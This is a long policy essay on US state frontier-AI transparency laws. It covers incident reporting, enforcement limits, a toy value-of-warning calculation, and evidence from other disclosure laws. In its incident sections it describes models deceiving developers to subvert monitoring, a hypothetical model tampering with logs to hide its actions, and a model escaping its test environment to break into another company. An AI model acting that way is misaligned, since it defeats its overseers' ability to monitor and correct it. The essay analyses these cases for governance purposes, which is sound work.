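# Does early warning about dangerous AI change outcomes when governments have no power to act on it?

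## What must AI developers report, and what may the state do with the report?

Between September 2025 and July 2026, three American states enacted laws on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first, followed by New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). All three require AI companies to publish plans for managing severe risks and to report serious incidents to the state. None lets the state order a company to stop, withdraw or change a model because the model is dangerous.

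A transparency-only law requires AI developers to disclose dangers and punishes failure to disclose, but gives the government no power to act on what is disclosed. Power to act means legal authority to order a developer to do something about a danger, such as halting, restricting or recalling a model. Early warning means information about a dangerous AI capability or incident that reaches a government before the main harm occurs. Critics of transparency-only laws argue that a government gains little from early warning of a danger it has no authority to address. Defenders reply that the information informs later legislation, lawsuits, purchasing decisions and defensive work.

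California's lawmakers openly chose that design. In the findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), they said they intended "to create more transparency" and added that safety would depend in part on developers taking due care. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing the law, describes the problem that the design is meant to ease. If lawmakers respond too early, they may entrench bad policy, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed, so the state starts by gathering evidence.

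### Frontier and open-weight models

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes frontier models as large general-purpose systems that developers train on vast datasets and reuse across many applications. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later rounds of refinement. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can monitor how customers use the model, change it or switch it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, and an order to the developer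 would not affect those copies.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer that releases a model's weights must make the same disclosures as one that sells access, because the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification. Someone who downloads the weights generally does not have to disclose anything, because the California Legislature defined a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, computing power above the threshold, and a person who adjusts a finished model with little computing power has not done so.

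### Who must report, and which events count

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and to publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model. Large frontier developers, those whose revenue together with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have further duties. Only they face the law's fines, so a smaller frontier developer that does not report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. The revenue threshold was $100 million in the July 2025 version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

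The definition of a reportable incident depends on another defined term, catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Falls in a company's share value do not count as property damage, and lawful federal activity and information already available elsewhere do not count as sources of catastrophic risk.

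With that in place, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

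Most of this list describes damage already done. If a thief copied the complete weights of a leading model, the developer would have no incident to report under the theft clause until someone was hurt. If a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's computers, the loss-of-control clause would not apply unless someone was physically injured. Such events happened in 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack that reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake.

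Only the deception clause can clearly lead to a report before anyone is hurt, and it is narrow. The deception must target the developer, so tricking a customer or an outside system does not qualify. The clause also excludes behaviour that researchers deliberately provoke in a test. Only the developer has the logs, and it makes the first judgement on whether the risk has "materially increased".

### One report, from discovery to the state's files

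Suppose that on 1 March 2027, staff at a large frontier developer find that a model working on the company's own code has been altering activity logs, so that the monitoring software misses some of the model's actions. They conclude that the deception clause applies. The company has 15 days from discovery, until 16 March, to report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes.

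The report can be brief. Cal OES must provide a reporting mechanism that collects the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company may amend the report if it learns more. The reporting section does not require it to attach logs, explain the cause or describe a remedy. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, finds that the laws in all three states require developers to report but do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence the company must keep. If the underlying records are gone, a government that wants to learn from an incident will find a one-paragraph summary hard to check.

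If the company discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to "an authority" appropriate to it, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be Cal OES. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one, and the wording leaves it unclear whether the company must still report separately to Cal OES.

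Cal OES might also receive no reports, because it may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's if that rule is at least substantially as strict. A developer that complies with the federal rule then satisfies the state's reporting section, even if the federal rule doesn't require any report to California.

### The disclosures that do not wait for an incident

Because the definition of an incident mostly covers events that have already caused injury, early warning is more likely to come from the law's other reporting channels. The least visible one covers internal use. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule it specifies in writing. In the log-tampering example,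 a candid summary might have described weaknesses in the monitoring before the model exploited them.

Other disclosures go to the public. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Before or at each release, it must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

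Employees can also report to the government. A developer may not use contracts to stop staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act, and may not punish them for doing so. The California Legislature used a slightly wider definition of an incident for these employees, in which unauthorised access to weights counts if it damages property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but does not expand what the company must report.

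The public sees little of what the state receives. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which journalists and citizens normally use to obtain government documents. The Legislature said disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES must also limit access to the internal-use summaries to personnel with a specific need to know.

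### What California may do with the information

Cal OES must review every incident report that a developer submits, but most of what the statute provides after that is discretionary. Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, which are the channel best suited to early warning, and the statute gives no express permission to share them. Whether Cal OES may share them anyway is open to argument.

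From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for employee reports. In August 2026, Cal OES's public reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offered a portal for filing and described what developers must file, but it had no figures on reports received. Because the incident definition is so narrow, a first count of zero would be very weak evidence of how many dangerous events occurred.

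A separate annual review could change which developers the law covers. By the same January date, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department took public comments until June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Its recommendations go to the Legislature, which would have to amend the law. The department does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

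Under SB 53, the state's only coercive tool is a fine. Only the Attorney General may sue, and a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer can be fined for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow that framework. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

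The act comes closest to regulating conduct by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company has promised to withhold a model until certain safeguards exist, and releases it without them, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Promises to publish are enforceable too. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including assessments of loss of control. But the company writes the promises and can revise them if it publishes the change and a justification, so a developer that promised little and kept its word would be hard to fine, however dangerous its model.

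### What the statute leaves out

SB 53 gives neither Cal OES nor the Attorney General authority to inspect a developer's premises, test a model or demand the records behind a report. Neither can use the act to halt a training run, delay or attach conditions to a release, restrict who may use a model, or order a recall. The act also sets no safety standard that models must meet. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the final bill describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks. The act allows court injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation.

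SB 53 also does not require a company to be able to switch its model off. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required this, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they had this ability, which the California State Assembly analysis called "a disclosure requirement only". The enacted text omits that disclosure requirement.

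These limits are specific to SB 53, which leaves remedies under existing law untouched. The Attorney General therefore keeps any investigative and court powers that other statutes confer, and lawsuits remain possible. Still, the state government sees gaps in its powers. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting and an emergency power to order a model shut down immediately. The shutdown power remains a proposal, but Newsom had by then signed two further bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with independent organisations that assess AI systems and with a state registry of AI auditors.

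### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, as Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four-part incident definition as SB 53, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so adding two states has not widened the range of events that developers must report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), regards the three laws as a de facto national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states.

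| Law | Incident report due | In force | What the state may do after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Within 15 days of discovery, to Cal OES | January 2026 | Pass it to the Legislature, Governor, federal government or state agencies; include it in an anonymised annual report from 2027; seek up to $1 million per disclosure or framework violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | Pass it to other government bodies; consider rules requiring more information; include it in an annual report from 2028; seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
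| Illinois, SB 315 | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe that an incident occurred, to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Pass it to the General Assembly, Governor, federal government or state agencies; include it in an annual report due by January 2029; seek the same maximum fines as New York |

New York improved the flow of information in several ways. Its office may forward the internal-use summaries as well as incident reports. A developer that follows an equivalent federal rule must send the office copies of its federal incident reports at the same time. The office may also consider requiring further information after an incident, which could fill part of the gap that LaRoche describes. But New York's lawmakers claimed less than California's about responding to a danger. California's lawmakers wrote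 in their findings that incident reporting lets government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", while New York's version of the sentence includes only "monitor effectively".

Under both newer laws, from January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the administrative costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. The requirement resembles licensing, but the registration provisions do not let officials reject a statement because a model is unsafe. The specific penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid costs.

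Illinois went further on verification, becoming the first state to require annual third-party audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill despite this requirement, the Daily Herald reported. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment must not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law's transparency requirements, describing any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Illinois officials will therefore be able to compare the company's account with an outsider's. However, the audit tests only compliance, so a company that followed a weak framework could pass. If the auditor finds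 that the company ignored its framework, the Attorney General can sue for a fine, but the model stays in service.

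## Why might a warning without authority be useless, and why might it still work?

Since Cal OES cannot order a developer to do anything about a dangerous model, critics conclude that an alarming incident report achieves little. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Information matters only if it changes a decision.
2. Under a transparency-only law, the body that receives the information has no relevant decision to make.
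3. The warning therefore changes nothing.

The first premise comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, in which information is valuable only to the extent that it improves what people do. A rain forecast has no practical value to someone who carries an umbrella every day. Few people in this debate dispute the first premise, but they disagree about the second.

### What the critics argue

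The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in its paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even if the company discovered it in a system the public was already using. The paper says the law lacks a way to verify that companies keep their commitments, a minimum standard for those commitments, a way to update the rules without new legislation, and an emergency response. Officials cannot tell whether a reassuring report is true if they have no way to verify it. With no minimum standard, a company could comply even if it announced that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

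However, the group does not take the third step. It calls SB 53 a good first step and objects mainly to Congress adopting it nationwide. Senator Wiener, by contrast, said in February 2026 that his law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* argues that disclosure disciplines companies only when it comes with enforcement and performance standards. It says a law like California's would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight". The law's fines depend on the Attorney General, who has to weigh AI cases against consumer protection, antitrust, environmental and civil rights work. A companion table, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial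 Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, rates the law no higher than "partial" on any of ten principles of AI governance.

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote that state's first AI safety bill, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that national security planners decide how they will respond to an attack before it happens. By that reasoning, a legislature that waits for a warning before creating any powers to act loses the time the warning was supposed to provide.

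### Who else makes decisions

The conclusion follows only if the body receiving the warning is the only one whose decisions affect the outcome. Defenders of transparency-only laws reply that many other people affect how much harm a dangerous model does. The developer can fix or withdraw it, legislators can write new rules, judges can award damages, buyers can choose another product, and network security teams can prepare for an attack.

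*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, describes several of these uses inside government. According to the report, officials who buy AI systems need to know what they are buying, legislators need to know what developers already do before deciding whether to require more, and enforcement staff need to know where to direct their limited time. An agency may also have relevant powers under an older law. If a warning concerned medical software, for example, a health regulator might be able to act even though Cal OES could not.

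Courts can also fill gaps in the law. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of all internet-connected machines within a day. Nobody had written rules for internet security, but a court convicted Morris under a general computer crime statute. Bommasani and colleagues use the case to show that oversight can exist without a specific law. The case also supports the critics, because the conviction came after the damage and the weaknesses Morris exploited remained.

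Federal officials have powers that California's agencies lack. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that on 12 June the federal government used export controls to block non-US citizens' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. SB 53 allows Cal OES to forward incident reports to the federal government, so a warning could still reach officials who can restrict a model, even though Cal OES cannot.

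The developer is best placed to act on a warning, because it usually learns of a danger first and can switch off its own system. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that by late August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. The company also asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for a national law with a mechanism for pausing development.

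No government ordered that pause, and SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the break-in. The episode therefore shows only that a developer will sometimes act on bad news, even when no law requires it to report that news. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in the same article doubted that competitors would follow, because only the leading companies are in a position to slow down. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI advertises how capable its unreleased models are and then takes credit for restraint.

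The reply also depends on the information reaching people who could use it. Because the public cannot request incident reports filed under SB 53, a hospital choosing an AI product or a lawyer preparing a lawsuit would have to rely on the developer's published framework and release reports. Bommasani and colleagues generally favour public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. They also suggest that agencies share anonymised findings with other developers, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. SB 53 does not list other developers among those who may receive a report from Cal OES. The reply is therefore more convincing for legislators and the developer than for buyers, courts and rival companies.

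### Trust, but verify

Defenders of early warning also have a reason to want the information before governments have the power to act on it. Bommasani and colleagues call the choice between acting too early, on thin evidence, and acting too late an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Waiting is risky because a sudden jump in AI capabilities could leave a government unprepared or unable to prevent harm.

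Their answer is to make companies produce the evidence. In a 2024 index, major AI developers scored an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on the world. Legislators who wrote detailed safety rules then would have had to guess what companies already did. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that transparency requirements were "evidence-generating policy", which would help the state aim later rules at the right problems.

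Under this approach, the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they understand the technology best, and then it or an independent expert verifies their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this as a beginning in their November 2026 Carnegie guide to implementing SB 53, writing that the law should not be "the final chapter" and that California still needs better ways of evaluating models and fuller information about serious incidents. Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar worked on both the guide and the California report, so the guide develops the report's reasoning rather than independently confirming it.

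Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, linked the expanded SB 53 to the "trust, but verify" approach, but the law relies much more on trust than on verification. According to CSIS, the bill gained a requirement for third-party evaluation that month and lost it before the final vote. Yet Bommasani and colleagues had written that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that someone independent must check what an industry claims. They pointed to tobacco companies, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public statements stressed uncertainty. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes that passage against SB 53, so the law's critics and defenders both rely on the same report. They differ over whether a state can usefully begin with disclosure and add verification later.

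Whether a warning without authority is useful depends partly on how quickly the legislature can act. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated" as threats changed. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year, so it could plausibly respond to what it learns. Congress can take years to amend a law even when most people agree that it should. The same statute could therefore be a reasonable first step for California but a poor one for the country. For this reason, the group wants any federal version to let an agency revise the rules itself and to give federal experts legal authority to act in an emergency.

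### The case for withholding powers

Some supporters see the state's limited power to act on a report as an advantage. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for avoiding rigid technical requirements and approval before release. The foundation argues that researchers have not agreed on standards for dangerous behaviour in AI, so the state should base its rules on demonstrated risks, not hypothetical ones. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute similarly calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

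The argument for warning without authority has some force, because a government with the power to stop models could stop safe ones by mistake. But a warning still requires somebody to use the information. Reason Foundation worries that companies will file quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed, making the few reports that matter hard to find. If the filings become a formality, it warns, legislators may turn to more restrictive measures.

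A more practical defence of SB 53 is that a stronger law was not available. CSIS compared six state bills with international and industry frameworks and found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while modest ones had passed. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", which had been one of the most controversial provisions of SB 1047. If the alternative was no law, SB 53 was worth passing even if it is only slightly useful.

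Critics reply that the compromise delayed stronger regulation. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, said that California could by now have been working on mandatory audits and a duty to prevent loss-of-control incidents. Newsom's support for an emergency shutdown authority in November 2026 shows that what is politically possible has also changed since CSIS finished its analysis that June.

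### How much is a warning worth?

A simple calculation with made-up numbers helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 if nobody responds. A warning system flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. Responding to a model causes a loss of 5, whether or not the model is dangerous.

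Out of every 100 models, 10 are dangerous. The system flags 8 of those and 9 of the 90 safe models, so more than half of its 17 flags are false. The table shows the average saving per model, compared with doing nothing, for responses of different strengths.

| Share of the loss that a response removes | Best policy without a warning | Best policy with a warning | What the warning adds |
|---|---|---|---|
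| 60% (the state can act) | Respond to every model: 0.1 × 60 − 5 = 1 | Respond to flagged models: 0.08 × 60 − 0.17 × 5 = 3.95 | 2.95 |
| 15% (only outsiders can act) | Respond to none: 0, because 0.1 × 15 − 5 = −3.5 | Respond to flagged models: 0.08 × 15 − 0.17 × 5 = 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10% (only outsiders can act, and less effectively) | Respond to none: 0 | Respond to none: 0, because 0.08 × 10 − 0.17 × 5 = −0.05 | 0 |

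The warning breaks even when a response removes about 11 per cent of the loss, because 0.08 times the loss removed then equals the 0.85 spent on responding to flagged models. Below that level, ignoring the flags is better, and the critics are right. Above it, the warning has some value even though the state can't act, but if a response removes 15 per cent of the loss, that value is only about an eighth of what the warning would add if the state could act.

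Powers and warnings are also worth more together than apart. In this example, a state that can act but has no warning saves 1 per model, outsiders who have a warning but no help from the state save 0.35, and a state with both powers and a warning saves 3.95. This supports the critics' demand for powers, but it also supports the defenders' claim that a reporting system is worth building first, provided the powers follow.

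The 11 per cent threshold depends on the burden of responding. If that burden were 1 instead of 5 for outsiders, the threshold would fall to about 2 per cent. Some responses are that easy, such as installing a software update a few days early, but replacing a supplier is harder.

The example also leaves out the cost of the warning system. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that collecting and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost the US federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost.

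### Delay, concealment and false reassurance

The calculation assumes that the warning arrives in time. The 15-day reporting period can delay it, and outsiders need more time to learn of the danger and respond. If half the loss has happened by then, a response that would have removed 15 per cent of the loss removes only 7.5 per cent, and the warning becomes worthless. For a state with powers, the same delay would reduce the share of the loss removed from 60 per cent to 30, and the warning would add 0.55 instead of 2.95.

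Developers may also conceal evidence of danger or avoid looking for it. If concealment cut the share of dangerous models flagged from 80 to 40 per cent, and false alarms stayed the same, outsiders would do better to ignore the flags (0.04 × 15 − 0.13 × 5 = −0.05). Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance has sometimes been low even where reporting is compulsory, and that such systems work best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce.

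Employees could reveal what a company hides, but California's Legislature weakened their protections shortly before passing its AI bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The amendments removed contractors from the protections, according to the California State Assembly committee analysis, and exempted false or misleading statements that a company had made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The San Francisco Public Press found that the law also gives the state no authority to review what companies redact from their published safety plans.

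Even a company that invites outsiders in can limit what they learn. When OpenAI let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate its 2026 break-in, it restricted their review to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities weeks before that period began. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, Mission Local reports.

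Giving the state more power could lead companies to conceal more, since a company that expects a report to trigger a recall has more reason to stay quiet. Aviation authorities try to overcome this reluctance by accepting some safety reports in confidence and offering limited immunity from enforcement. A transparency-only law removes part of the motive for silence without offering confidentiality or immunity, an advantage that the calculation leaves out.

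The table's most serious omission is false reassurance, which could make a reporting law worse than none. Buyers may test products less carefully because they assume that the state is watching, and legislators may believe that they have dealt with the problem. The table leaves out these effects and values a useless warning at zero, since people can ignore it. If the abandoned precautions would have prevented just 5 per cent of the loss from a dangerous model, losing them would raise the average loss per model by 0.5, which is more than the 0.35 that the warning adds when only outsiders respond.

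Some scholars call this kind of failure "transparency washing", or disclosure that replaces real change. To guard against it, Bommasani and colleagues propose publishing the information so that people outside government can act on it, and deciding in advance how officials will analyse it and use it in decisions. California had not reached that stage in August 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing that month that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

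## Have disclosure laws in other fields changed behaviour?

Evidence from disclosure laws can help show whether outside pressure can substitute for a regulator's orders. American lawmakers have required companies to disclose hazards since the 1980s, and researchers have measured what followed for factory emissions, stolen personal data, mine accidents and restaurant hygiene. Most of these researchers use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group covered by the law with the change over the same period in a group that is not. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the law, and critics often dispute this assumption.

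### Toxic emissions

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, comes closest to a transparency-only law. A manufacturing plant that releases more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report the quantity to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes it. The inventory sets no limit on releases, but reported releases fell by more than 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994, according to Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*.

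The EPA published the first figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined whether they were new information to journalists and investors. According to a draft of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, Hamilton estimated that a firm's share price fell by 0.3 per cent, or $4.1 million in value, on the day of disclosure. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the firms whose shares had fallen furthest later cut their emissions most.

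That pattern fits the theory that publication embarrasses a company, investors punish it and managers clean up. But a firm with an unusually bad first year would tend to report a lower figure later even if nobody had put pressure on it. A one-day loss of 0.3 per cent also seems a weak reason to rebuild a production line, so if disclosure did cause the cuts, managers probably had other worries too, such as bad publicity or stricter future regulation.

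It is hard to tell how much of the 45 per cent fall was real, and how much of it the inventory caused. Nobody kept a national record of these emissions before the law, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. The plants also supply the figures themselves. A plant that drops just below the threshold disappears from the data, and one that switches to an unlisted chemical reports an improvement whether or not the substitute is safer.

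Other rules were also changing factories. Bui linked the inventory to Census data on individual petroleum refineries and used differences between states to look for the cause of the reductions. Refineries must meet limits on ordinary air pollution, and the equipment they install to do so can also capture toxic chemicals. The evidence on the public's response is mixed. Sanders, an economist at the College of William and Mary, found that an expansion of the inventory led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution, whereas earlier researchers had found no effect on household behaviour.

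### Stolen personal data

Between 2003 and 2018 every American state passed a law requiring organisations to notify people whose personal data they had lost. Such a law could reduce identity theft in two ways. People who receive a notice can cancel a card or freeze their credit, and companies may improve their security to avoid having to send one.

States passed breach notification laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one. The published paper, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. The draft had put the reduction at 5.7 per cent. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported at the time that an earlier version, with data up to 2007, had found only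 2 per cent. The effect is small, and its estimated size depends on the years and methods that researchers choose.

The complaints are also an imperfect measure. Many victims never complain, and in one survey the draft cites, 56 per cent of victims did not know how the thief had obtained their information.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, re-examined the question using about twenty years of data and a newer method, synthetic control. The method compares each state that adopted a law with a weighted average of states without that law, chosen to closely match the adopting state's earlier rates of identity theft. The difference between the two after adoption is the estimated effect. Kesari applied this separately to different provisions, so the results cannot be added together.

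| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Notify the people affected (the basic law) | −5.55% |
| Also notify a state regulator, usually the attorney general | −9.58% |
| Also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Notify within a fixed time | −9.32% |
| Let individuals sue | −3.40% |
| Notify when a thief takes encrypted data along with the key | −11.46% |
| Notify even when the company judges the risk to be low | +4.91% |

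The last result is surprising. Kesari found little support for the explanation that extra notices prompted more people to complain without any rise in crime. Another possible explanation is that people who receive too many notices stop reading them, as critics of these laws have long warned. If so, the narrow definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53 has the advantage of limiting the number of reports, although it leaves out many events that were plainly serious.

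Two other studies reached opposite conclusions about whether the laws made companies more secure. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches and no later fall in misuse of the data. They call these results precisely estimated nulls, meaning the data were good enough to rule out a sizeable effect. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports a significant fall in breaches and finds that companies under these laws were more likely to appoint executives with computing expertise and to repair weak internal controls.

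The number of reported breaches is an unreliable measure of whether a disclosure law works. Romanosky and colleagues point out that many breaches are recorded only once disclosure becomes compulsory, so a law that reduces breaches can appear to increase them. The same will be true of AI incidents. If Cal OES receives more reports in 2028 than in 2027, the models may have become more dangerous, or developers may have become more honest. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the effectiveness of breach laws "far from settled", which seems right. The better estimates range from no effect to a reduction of around a tenth.

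### Mine safety records

The effect of publicity is easier to isolate in mining. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. The government already published those records elsewhere, so any effect of the requirement must come from putting known facts in front of investors.

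Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines with SEC-registered owners to other mines. In a conference version of the paper, Christensen and colleagues reported that safety citations and injuries both fell by about 11 per cent. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, gives the figures from a working paper covering 151 registered owners: about 11 per cent fewer citations per hour of inspection and 13 per cent fewer injuries.

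Productivity appears to have declined as well, which suggests that companies put real effort into safety. Citations, which government inspectors issue, also fell, making it harder to argue that mines simply recorded fewer injuries. Investors reacted to the disclosures too. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, reports that a company lost 0.39 per cent of its value on average after disclosing an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues to get miners out of a hazardous area.

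The study's weak point is its comparison group, because SEC-registered companies tend to be larger and more visible than other mine owners. If campaigners or inspectors began to press large companies harder at about the same time, the effect of that pressure could look like an effect of disclosure. Still, this is the best evidence that where information appears can matter even when the information is old.

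### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades were for years one of the most celebrated disclosure policies. In January 1998 the county began issuing cards with letter grades based on its inspections, and most of its cities soon required restaurants to display them in the window. Inspectors had already been scoring the same restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

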